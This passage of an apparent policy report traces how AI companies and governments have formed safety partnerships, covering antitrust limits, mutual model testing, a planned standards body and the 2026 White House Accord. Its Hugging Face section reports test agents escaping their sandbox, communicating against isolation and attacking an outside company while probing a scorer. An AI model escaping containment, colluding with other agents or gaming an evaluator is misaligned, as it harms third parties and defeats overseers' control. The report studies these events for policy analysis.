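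The Accord makes it less likely that the present administration would sue over the meetings, but a later administration, a state or a group of customers still could. Customers normally have four years to sue for damages, so the companies could face claims over a meeting in late 2026 until late 2030, well into the next president's term. The government could protect them much better by bringing the meetings under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. Until then, the companies would be wise to invite antitrust lawyers, keep to an agenda and avoid discussing release plans.

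### How much delay the law explains

Antitrust law can't explain most of the delay in forming AI safety partnerships. When OpenAI called for cooperation on safety in 2019, companies could already rely on the 1984 research law and the 2000 guidelines, and the guidelines stayed in place for another five years. Companies set up few joint bodies in that time. Chip makers, although direct rivals, agreed to form SEMATECH under the same 1984 law in less than a year.

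Competition law has probably mattered more since the agencies withdrew the guidelines, and more still since the subscribers sued. It can add delay even when nobody expects to lose in court, because legal advice is an upfront cost, and upfront costs can stop a worthwhile deal (see section 2).

If a company wants to test a rival's unreleased models and only doubts about the law hold it back, it should register the project or ask for a business review letter. Whether companies do this is one way to tell if their legal fears are real or an excuse. Felstead found in 2025 that no leading AI company had asked for a letter. But that was before the Justice Department relaunched the letters, and a pending request would normally stay private, so it is too early to conclude that the companies are not serious. If none of them has requested a letter or registered a joint testing project by the end of 2027,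 it will seem more likely that they are using the law as an excuse.

### Trade secrets, liability and European law

A waiver of antitrust law would leave other legal obstacles in place. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that shares a safety method without a confidentiality agreement may lose its rights to it. An agreement solves that problem, but if a company sees a rival's method under one and later develops something similar by itself, the rival may accuse it of theft. Companies can reduce this risk by having an outside body do the testing, or by temporarily keeping staff who see a rival's secrets away from their own product teams.

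Sharing safety information can also create evidence for a lawsuit. Suppose a testing partner warns an AI company that its model helps users write malicious software, and the company releases it anyway. Someone who later suffers an attack can use the warning to show that the company knew of the danger. A cautious lawyer may therefore prefer that nobody else test the model. The partners also need to decide who pays if they approve a model that then causes harm. They can settle this in a contract, but outsiders can still sue them all. Holland & Knight also lists export controls, state AI laws and directors' duties to shareholders as problems.

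European competition law is also broad, but it gives companies a clearer way to argue that their cooperation does more good than harm. Under Article 101 of the EU's main treaty, an agreement that restricts competition can still be lawful if it meets four conditions:

- It improves products or promotes technical progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
- The restrictions are necessary to achieve it.
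- The companies still face real competition.

EU law can exempt an agreement between competitors if it improves production or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefits, restricts competition no more than necessary, and doesn't eliminate competition. An agreed slowdown would struggle to meet the first and last conditions, especially if every leading company joined. A separate regulation exempts many joint research agreements between companies with modest market shares. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield examined 14 forms of cooperation between AI companies, mostly under European law, and warned that tension with competition law could discourage companies from cooperating.

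The EU's competition chief seems unlikely to welcome an agreement among rivals to slow down. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports her view that competition reduces the dangers of AI, though she also raised the need to regulate AI companies. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales, and an American waiver would not bind it. Companies that sell their models in both the US and the EU would therefore need to satisfy the authorities in both before they could safely agree to slow down.

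## The record of agreements among AI companies

AI companies have worked together on safety since 2016. They agreed quickly when the work cost little money and revealed no secrets. An agreement to share information took longer, and no group of companies has publicly agreed to slow down together.

| Effort | What a company gives up | First public proposal | Agreement | First joint output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
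| Partnership on AI | Money and staff time | September 2016 | September 2016 | April 2019 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Money and staff time | July 2023 | July 2023 | October 2023 |
| The Forum's information sharing | Secrecy about faults and dangerous abilities | July 2023 | March 2025 | Not public |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other | Control over what others publish about its models | Unclear | Early summer 2025 | August 2025 |
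| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Privacy of its internal work | September 2026 | In progress | None so far |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The last word on its safety rules | July 2026 | None announced | None |
| A common slowdown | Freedom to train and release models | 2023 | None | None |

The first two bodies have the same date for proposal and agreement because their founders settled the terms in private before announcing anything. The founders therefore took longer to agree than the table shows.

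### Two founding bodies

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016 and published a list of principles the same day. They took about a year to find an executive director. The partnership's first major report, which warned American courts against relying on algorithms to decide whom to jail before trial, came out in April 2019, 31 months after the announcement.

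The Partnership on AI had dozens of members, including universities and campaign groups, and members with such different aims need time to agree on a text. It also had little influence over the companies. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned in 2020 and said it had seen no sign that the Partnership changed how its corporate members behaved.

The Frontier Model Forum started with only four members, all companies that build or sell advanced AI. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) reported that they planned to promote safety research, standards and independent evaluations, and that they invited other companies to join. Within three months the Forum had a director, a research fund of more than $10 million and a short paper on how its members attack their own models to find faults. The paper mostly described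 what members already did, so they had to make few concessions to write it.

The Forum's four founders were also under outside pressure to create it, because five days before the announcement they had all promised the White House that they would set up or join such a body.

### Twenty months to an information-sharing agreement

When the four companies founded the Forum in July 2023, they also promised to create secure ways of sharing information about AI risks. Members signed an agreement to do so in March 2025, 20 months later. It covers three kinds of information:

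- vulnerabilities, such as a trick that gets around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as an attempt to steal a model or tamper with it
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon

The last kind is the most sensitive, because a company that reports a dangerous ability also tells its rivals how advanced its model is. In the race model in section 2, that knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

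Banks took 24 months to get from a public proposal to their own information-sharing centre, so the Forum's 20 months is not unusually slow. But the banks' centre had to suit a whole industry, while the Forum had six members at most. Hiring staff accounts for a few of the 20 months. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, which raised the number of pairs of companies from six to 15 and may have reopened terms the founders had already discussed. The companies also had no deadline. Outsiders can't tell when serious talks began, but if they began only in 2024, the bargaining itself took less than 20 months.

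The Forum does not appear to have published how many reports its members have exchanged since signing the agreement, or an example of a report that led a company to fix something. Many more organisations signed up to receive the US government's cyber warnings than contributed any (see section 6). The Forum's members may do much better, since they are few and know each other, but outsiders can't tell from the signatures alone.

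### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In early summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to run their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results that August. Each company switched off some of the outer safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

Anthropic reported that OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes.

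The exchange took only months because just two companies had to agree, and neither had to found an organisation, pay into a fund or write a new test. The models were already on the market, so each company risked some embarrassment but revealed no plans. Testing unreleased models would be more useful, since the developer could still fix what the rival found, but it would also show the rival what the developer planned to release. In September 2026 Elon Musk proposed that AI companies test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). His proposal came more than a year after the first exchange, which suggests that the companies had not made such testing a habit.

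### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called for AI companies to give outside evaluators permanent access and committed Anthropic to doing so. OpenAI promised to match that commitment. Both companies called this "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*.

On 3 December Michael Sellitto, an Anthropic policy executive, said the company was working with organisations such as Accenture and METR to place auditors inside it. Accenture is a consulting firm, and METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Sellitto compared the auditors to the supervisors who work inside banks.

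Anthropic could move from a promise to practical arrangements in under 12 weeks because it needed no rival's consent. It also chooses whom to admit and can let an auditor's contract run out, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor who finds fault with it. Accenture has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, since it has sold services built on Claude under a partnership the two companies announced in December 2025. A published contract that guaranteed the evaluators a fixed term and the right to report what they found would remove some of the doubt about their independence.

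### The Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

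METR published the findings of its investigation in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

The victim did not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so it would not have received warnings even if members had exchanged them perfectly. A sharing agreement that covers only AI developers leaves out the hosting companies, hospitals and government offices that the developers' agents might attack.

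On 28 July, a week after OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection public, about 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the development of AI that builds AI. The letter didn't bind their employers, but it showed executives that many of their own researchers would support a slowdown.

The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* presents the letter as part of a campaign that effective altruists, a movement with a long interest in AI risk, had planned in advance. Its evidence is that two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter, and that their leaders and funders have ties to the movement. The speed does suggest that somebody had prepared. But shared funders and past jobs don't show that 1,300 employees signed something they didn't believe. Preparing a proposal early isn't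 a fault, and it can help, because a plan written in the weeks after an accident tends to fit only that accident (Section 6).

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his essay on 12 September, seven weeks after the letter. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps, which become harder as they bring in more parties:

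1. AI companies admit outside evaluators, which each company can do alone.
2. The leading companies coordinate on safety standards and on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic and authoritarian governments coordinate with each other.

Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him the same day, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued that AI companies already have strong reasons to move at a safe pace. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, called warnings that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible".

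None of the three supporters said how much his company would slow down or when it would start. Vagueness is also the safest course for companies that subscribers are now suing over an alleged agreement. *Coordinated pausing*, described in section 7, had proposed a more specific plan for joint pauses three years earlier. By section 1's rule for choosing a start date, the idea of a common slowdown has therefore gone more than three years without an agreement.

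### Limits on speed and limits on ability

The companies tried again on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from what companies should agree among themselves to what the law should require of them. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and for a requirement that companies prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, quotes Amodei as saying that only a law can ensure that every company complies.

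Anthropic and OpenAI both want a common rule, but they want different ones. Anthropic proposes to slow AI improvement by making a company wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable new model to improve the next one. OpenAI's thresholds limit how far AI may improve before someone checks the safeguards. A company could satisfy either rule and break the other. The two companies could adopt both rules, but if each prefers the one that suits its own plans, they are close to the war of attrition in section 2.

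Anthropic has started to act alone. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has put off the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During the wait, it will not use the model for research on making the next one more capable, but it may use it for safety research after checking that this is safe.

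The delay matters because AI now does a growing share of the work of building AI. Sellitto said by August Claude led 26% of the process of building a new model, up from about zero at the start of the year.

Fourteen days is between a sixth and a quarter of the wait Amodei wants the law to require. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each wait holds up all work on the next one. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 134 days, and a 90-day wait to 210. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model. Still, a company that waited 90 days when its competitors did not could fall well behind. The gap between 14 days and the legal requirement Amodei wants is therefore a rough guide to how much competition limits what Anthropic will do by itself, though he describes the 14 days as a first step and may lengthen them.

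Some people doubt that a company can improve its industry by example. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front of the race to have any influence, which encourages its rivals to race harder too. He also thinks that even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what is needed. A six-week delay at Anthropic is some evidence against the charge that the company only talks, but leading by example works only if rivals follow. OpenAI's pauses in training this year came after its agents had caused incidents.

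### The planned Standards Authority

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed the most ambitious joint project on 14 July 2026, an American body that would test the most powerful models before release. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokers, and that it could slow the industry if necessary. Companies would pay for the body and the government would oversee it, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026).

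OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Information that the talks had started before Amodei's essay (*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*).

Almost everything else outsiders know about the plan also comes from unnamed people. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body, with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft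 White House order stalled.

The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn relayed the report in more detail. According to 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Authority would:

- support tests by outside organisations before companies release a model
- write rules for reporting safety and security incidents
- spell out how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
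- accredit independent auditors

This is less than Hassabis asked for. The list includes no power to slow the industry, and the reports do not explain how the Authority would punish a company that broke its rules.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI has the resources to test ever more complex models, and wanted more tests in addition to those it already runs. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has separately asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. If the Authority ran its own tests, it could pay for better staff and more computing power than CAISI can, but the companies would be paying their own examiner. Nuclear operators have paid their own examiner since 1980, under a regulator that could shut down a plant.

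The group also had not settled who could join or what counts as a frontier model. The Authority would set the tests that decide which models need checking. If it fixed the threshold at the ability of today's best models, the rules would cover more developers every year as cheaper models caught up. If it instead raised the threshold as the best models improved, developers behind the leaders would never be covered, however dangerous their models became.

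The group was also considering candidates for the top jobs, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was on the list of possible scientific advisers. If she took the post while METR had staff inside Anthropic, she would be running an auditor and advising the body that decides who is fit to audit AI companies. The companies had not yet approached some of the people on the list.

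None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch by 4 December. If they launch on 31 December, it will be five and a half months after Hassabis's proposal, faster than the seven or eight months nuclear operators took to found INPO. But the launch would only be an agreement. The Authority's first output would be a published standard or an accredited auditor, which may come too late for the first round of audits. On 3 December the companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will probably have to choose auditors before the Authority can accredit any.

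### How FINRA differs

FINRA can discipline brokers because the law requires almost every American firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and an expelled firm loses its right to deal with the public. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

An AI company that left the Standards Authority, or never joined, could keep releasing models. As the reports describe it, the Authority would therefore start out more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme in section 4. Its independent audits, however, would be an important improvement on that programme's self-grading.

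The brokers' system was voluntary at first, however. In 1938, Congress let brokers form associations to police themselves, and FINRA's predecessor registered with the government the next year. Most firms had a strong reason to join, because members could offer each other discounts that they refused to outsiders. Congress made membership compulsory for almost all brokers only in 1983.

The Authority could also start as a voluntary body if it had something of value to withhold from non-members, such as a certificate. Withholding safety tests would leave non-members' models less safe (see Section 5), so the Authority could publish its tests for everyone and certify only companies that pass an audit. Hospitals, banks or insurers could then insist on certified models. It is hard to predict whether they would, since many customers may care more about price and performance.

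FINRA's founders also had legal backing from the start, whereas the Authority's founders would be three leading rivals writing rules together with no agency to approve them.

### Would the Authority shut out smaller developers?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules, but objects to who writes them, who may take part and whom they protect. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, similarly calls the law that Amodei wants "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance and businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

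As Sacks points out, fixed compliance costs take up a larger share of a smaller company's sales. If audits and tests cost $20 million a year, a company with $40 billion in annual sales would spend 0.05% of that on compliance, while one with $200 million would spend 10%.

But both plans would spare most small developers. Amodei wants his rules to apply only to companies with models at or near the frontier, and the Authority's planners don't expect the first round to include Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download and change. A company that can afford to train a frontier model can probably afford to have it audited. The cost argument will become stronger if the threshold stays fixed and smaller companies reach it.

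Advocates of AI safety reply that small models can be dangerous too, particularly ones that users can download, because a user can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. If the advocates are right, exempting open models protects competition but leaves some of the danger unaddressed. The exemption would also put Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the position of the paying members in section 2.

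The exemption does not resolve Gomez's complaint. A developer below the threshold is exempt today, but three of its largest competitors would decide what it must do once it crosses the threshold. They could use a standard against open models, as the steel-pipe makers in section 7 used one against plastic pipe. For instance, they could require a developer to be able to switch off every copy of its model.

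The companies could answer him by giving smaller developers votes on the threshold and the tests without charging them for audits. FINRA reserves three seats on its board for small firms and gives people from outside the industry more seats than it gives brokers. The Authority could copy both rules, though a larger and more varied board would probably take longer to agree on its first standard.

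## The record of agreements between AI companies and governments

AI companies usually sign a statement within weeks when the White House asks them to, but they have taken nine months to two and a half years to agree to government tests of their unreleased models. A government can also drop a partnership after an election, or give in to companies that never wanted to join it.

| Arrangement | First public proposal | Agreement | First joint output |
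|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | May 2023 (first meeting) | July 2023 | The text itself |
| British testing | June 2023 | June 2023 | May 2024 |
| US AI Safety Institute's consortium | November 2023 | February 2024 | Unclear |
| US testing, OpenAI and Anthropic | November 2023 | August 2024 | November 2024 |
| US testing, Google, Microsoft and xAI | November 2023 | May 2026 | Not public |
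| Homeland Security's AI safety board | October 2023 | April 2024 | November 2024 |
| Public-private regulator | July 2026 | None | None |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | September 2026 | The text itself |
| Paris call | June 2026 (first talks) | November 2026 | The text itself |

### The White House commitments of 2023

On 4 May 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eleven weeks later those four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, signed eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks with each other and with governments, and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

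Signing required little of the first seven companies. The July text covered only models more powerful than any already on the market, so it did not apply to anything they were selling. It set no penalties, and some promises, such as "protecting children", were too vague to check.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the commitments, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

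The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. Membership itself helped companies earn points for sharing information, but that can explain only a small part of the gap, because at most two of the 30 indicators depended on membership.

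Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another because Palantir has no points in the text and full marks in the table. At least ten companies scored zero in either case. Companies scored highest on marking AI-made audio and images, at 92%, but half of them did not make such models and received most of those points automatically.

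The results on information sharing depended on how much a company had to reveal:

| What the company had to do | Companies that earned the point |
|---|---|
| Join a forum or other mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies beyond what it published | 9 of 16 |
| Belong to a forum whose members share information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Share private information with the government | 2 of 16 |

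All 16 companies acted on the same promise by joining the US AI Safety Institute's consortium, which earned them the first point. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed the government anything private, and they earned the last point by signing agreements that let the institute test their models.

A company could have kept its commitments and still scored low, because most of them did not require companies to publish what they had done, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scoring also took some judgement. The two researchers agreed 76% of the time before discussion, which Wang and colleagues call substantial, but with only two possible scores they would have agreed about half the time by chance.

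The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to the commitments. Testing whether the commitments had an effect would require comparing the signatories with companies that never signed, as in the comparison of chemical companies in section 4.

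After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their voluntary commitments, and only some said yes (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The new administration revoked Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments in place, perhaps because officials did not have to act to maintain them.

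### Testing agreements under two presidents

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also invited organisations to join a research consortium that month, and named more than 200 members in February 2024. The members worked on guidelines and methods, and did not have to show unreleased models to anyone. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies used the consortium to give the government private information.

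In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models, nine months after the institute opened. In November, a year after it opened, the institute and its British counterpart published the results of their joint tests on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Trump took office two months later. In June 2025 his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute CAISI. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* quotes him as saying that previous governments had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. But CAISI kept the job of negotiating voluntary agreements with AI developers and testing their models for dangerous abilities, and it gained the task of looking for hidden flaws in foreign models.

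Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May 2026, 30 months after the institute opened and 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also renegotiated their 2024 deals to fit Trump's AI policy. According to CAISI, the new agreements allow testing on classified systems, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.

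It isn't clear why the second group took so much longer. The change of administration probably caused some of the delay, because companies had little reason to negotiate with an institute that might close. The companies may also have become more willing to agree once a mandatory alternative seemed possible. The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering compulsory reviews of models before release. Those reports came too late to have prompted the negotiations, but the companies may have heard about the idea earlier.

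The agreements soon ran into a dispute inside the government. In June Trump signed an executive order that created a second, mostly classified, testing process. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that under the order, national security agencies set a secret threshold for dangerous hacking ability. If a participating developer's model crosses it, the government asks for access up to 30 days before the developer releases the model even to selected partners. The head of the National Security Agency both helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process can catch a mistake.

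Before the White House had finished the order, its officials told CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements, according to anonymous sources in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. The same sources said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve CAISI, and a company that has spent months negotiating with one office has good reason to object when another takes over.

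The administration said it had finished its testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that three of CAISI's senior officials would move to the White House. An unnamed White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* says some people think the move could bring CAISI more influence and money, while others fear it will let the White House soften or suppress findings.

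### The British institute

In June 2023 British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models. The government opened its AI Safety Institute that November. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading companies had still not let the institute test models before release. The institute published its first test results in May, without naming the models. By June, Anthropic had let it test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

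Britain immediately announced a promise of "early or priority access" and had results after 11 months, but the promise did not specify what that access meant, which left the companies free to argue about it later. The United States spent nine months on an agreement and had results after 12. Writing down the terms first seems to have added very little time overall, though two cases are too few to be sure.

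The British institute has also had more money and a steadier mandate. Chatham House, a London think tank, reports that the government committed £100 million over two years when it announced the institute, and that the major AI laboratories spend more than that in a week. A new government took office in July 2024 and later changed "Safety" to "Security" in the name, but the institute kept testing models and publishing results. Like CAISI, it depends on companies' consent, since Parliament has not given it the power to demand access to a model.

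### The regulator that did not form

The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning (see section 8) might have been a joint project with the government. According to 李's summary of a report by The Information, the White House had considered a public-private AI regulator and drafted an executive order, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

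This account rests on unnamed sources and appears not to have been independently confirmed. Zuckerberg and Huang publicly criticised calls to slow AI down, but it is less certain that they killed the order, because Trump may not have needed much persuading. The same month, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The midterm elections were also approaching, and an order that divided the industry might have seemed a poor use of his time.

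The two companies' businesses do give them reasons to oppose a regulator that the other three wanted. Suppose the regulator made every leading AI company wait two months before training its next model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would all lose time, but none would fall behind the others. Nvidia sells chips to all of them, so several of its largest customers might delay their orders at once. Its loss would be small if other buyers took the chips, but it would still gain nothing from the wait.

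Meta earns most of its money from advertising and has been trying to catch up with the leaders in AI. A delay that applied to everyone would make catching up harder. Meta has also released many open models, which a regulator might treat more strictly because nobody can recall them. The three leaders mainly offer access to models they run themselves, so they can switch off a dangerous one. They also sell to banks and other cautious customers, who might value a government's approval.

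These interests don't prove that anyone was insincere. Huang may believe that warnings about AI are exaggerated, and the leaders may believe them. But the war of attrition in section 2 assumes that both sides prefer an agreement to none. If Meta and Nvidia preferred no regulator, waiting longer would not have persuaded them to accept one.

A private body can go ahead without the companies that oppose it. Making the government a partner gives those companies a chance to stop the partnership from outside, because a president can hear their objections before he signs an order. But a regulator created by the government might have been able to bind them.

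### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 commitments, were not among the signatories. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, which asks each company for four layers of control:

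1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

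Meta and Nvidia signed the Accord even though they had reportedly opposed a regulator, and Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step". Each company designs its own controls and chooses its own auditor, so nobody outside can order it to delay a model. Mondaq points out that the Accord contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. It doesn't define an independent auditor, specify what the auditor must test, or require anyone to publish the results. It also doesn't specify what a board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious danger.

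The Accord is 308 words long. In the Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the FTC, said it lacks the specific guidelines on tests and transparency reports that the Biden-era commitments contained. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law". When reporters asked how the White House would monitor the companies, it did not directly answer.

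Supporters of the Accord can point to its outside audit. The 2023 commitments promised testing by outside experts but did not ask anyone to check whether a company's whole system of controls worked. The Accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. According to Mondaq, the Accord may matter most as a model for such a law, because a duty to have effective controls would go out of date more slowly than detailed technical rules.

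The signatories had no dates to meet until 3 December, nine weeks after the ceremony, when their representatives met members of the administration's AI task force. CNA reports the following schedule:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed its internal team, hired an external auditor, and announced how it will put its controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for its internal controls |
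| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance (the companies "will aim to" do this) |

The Accord is easier to check because it sets dates, such as the New Year deadline for hiring an auditor. But the auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards are due. An auditor who starts in December will have to either wait for the standards or help write them, which would make it harder to judge them independently later.

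The White House has not announced any penalty for missing these dates, which makes them weaker than the deadlines in section 3. The companies may still take them seriously, because the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others and could ask about a missed date. The Accord also commits the companies to regular meetings on standards. Section 7 covers the antitrust risks of these meetings.

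A broader government plan may follow. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy, with a report on risks and opportunities due within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If the period began that day, the report is due by 1 February 2027, the day after the last of the Accord's deadlines. If the companies expected the report to recommend different controls, they would have little reason to build expensive ones before then.

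### The Paris call

French president Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 people on 9 November 2026, many of them by video, to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The meeting followed contacts between political leaders and AI companies at a G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). It ended with a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, less than five months after the summit.

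Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026) lists the signatories:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- **Other organisations:** AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI

BetaKit notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone, although their leaders took part in the meeting, as did the US treasury secretary. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union, even though it writes AI rules for three of the six governments that signed.

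The Paris call is more specific than the Accord about what outsiders should learn. Its signatories promised to develop a common way of evaluating advanced models and to publish non-sensitive results in a public repository, in a standard format. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts test their models and to build ways to shut the models down. The governments promised secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who pays for large-scale damage caused by AI, including damage across borders. They will also study whether to create a new body for international cooperation.

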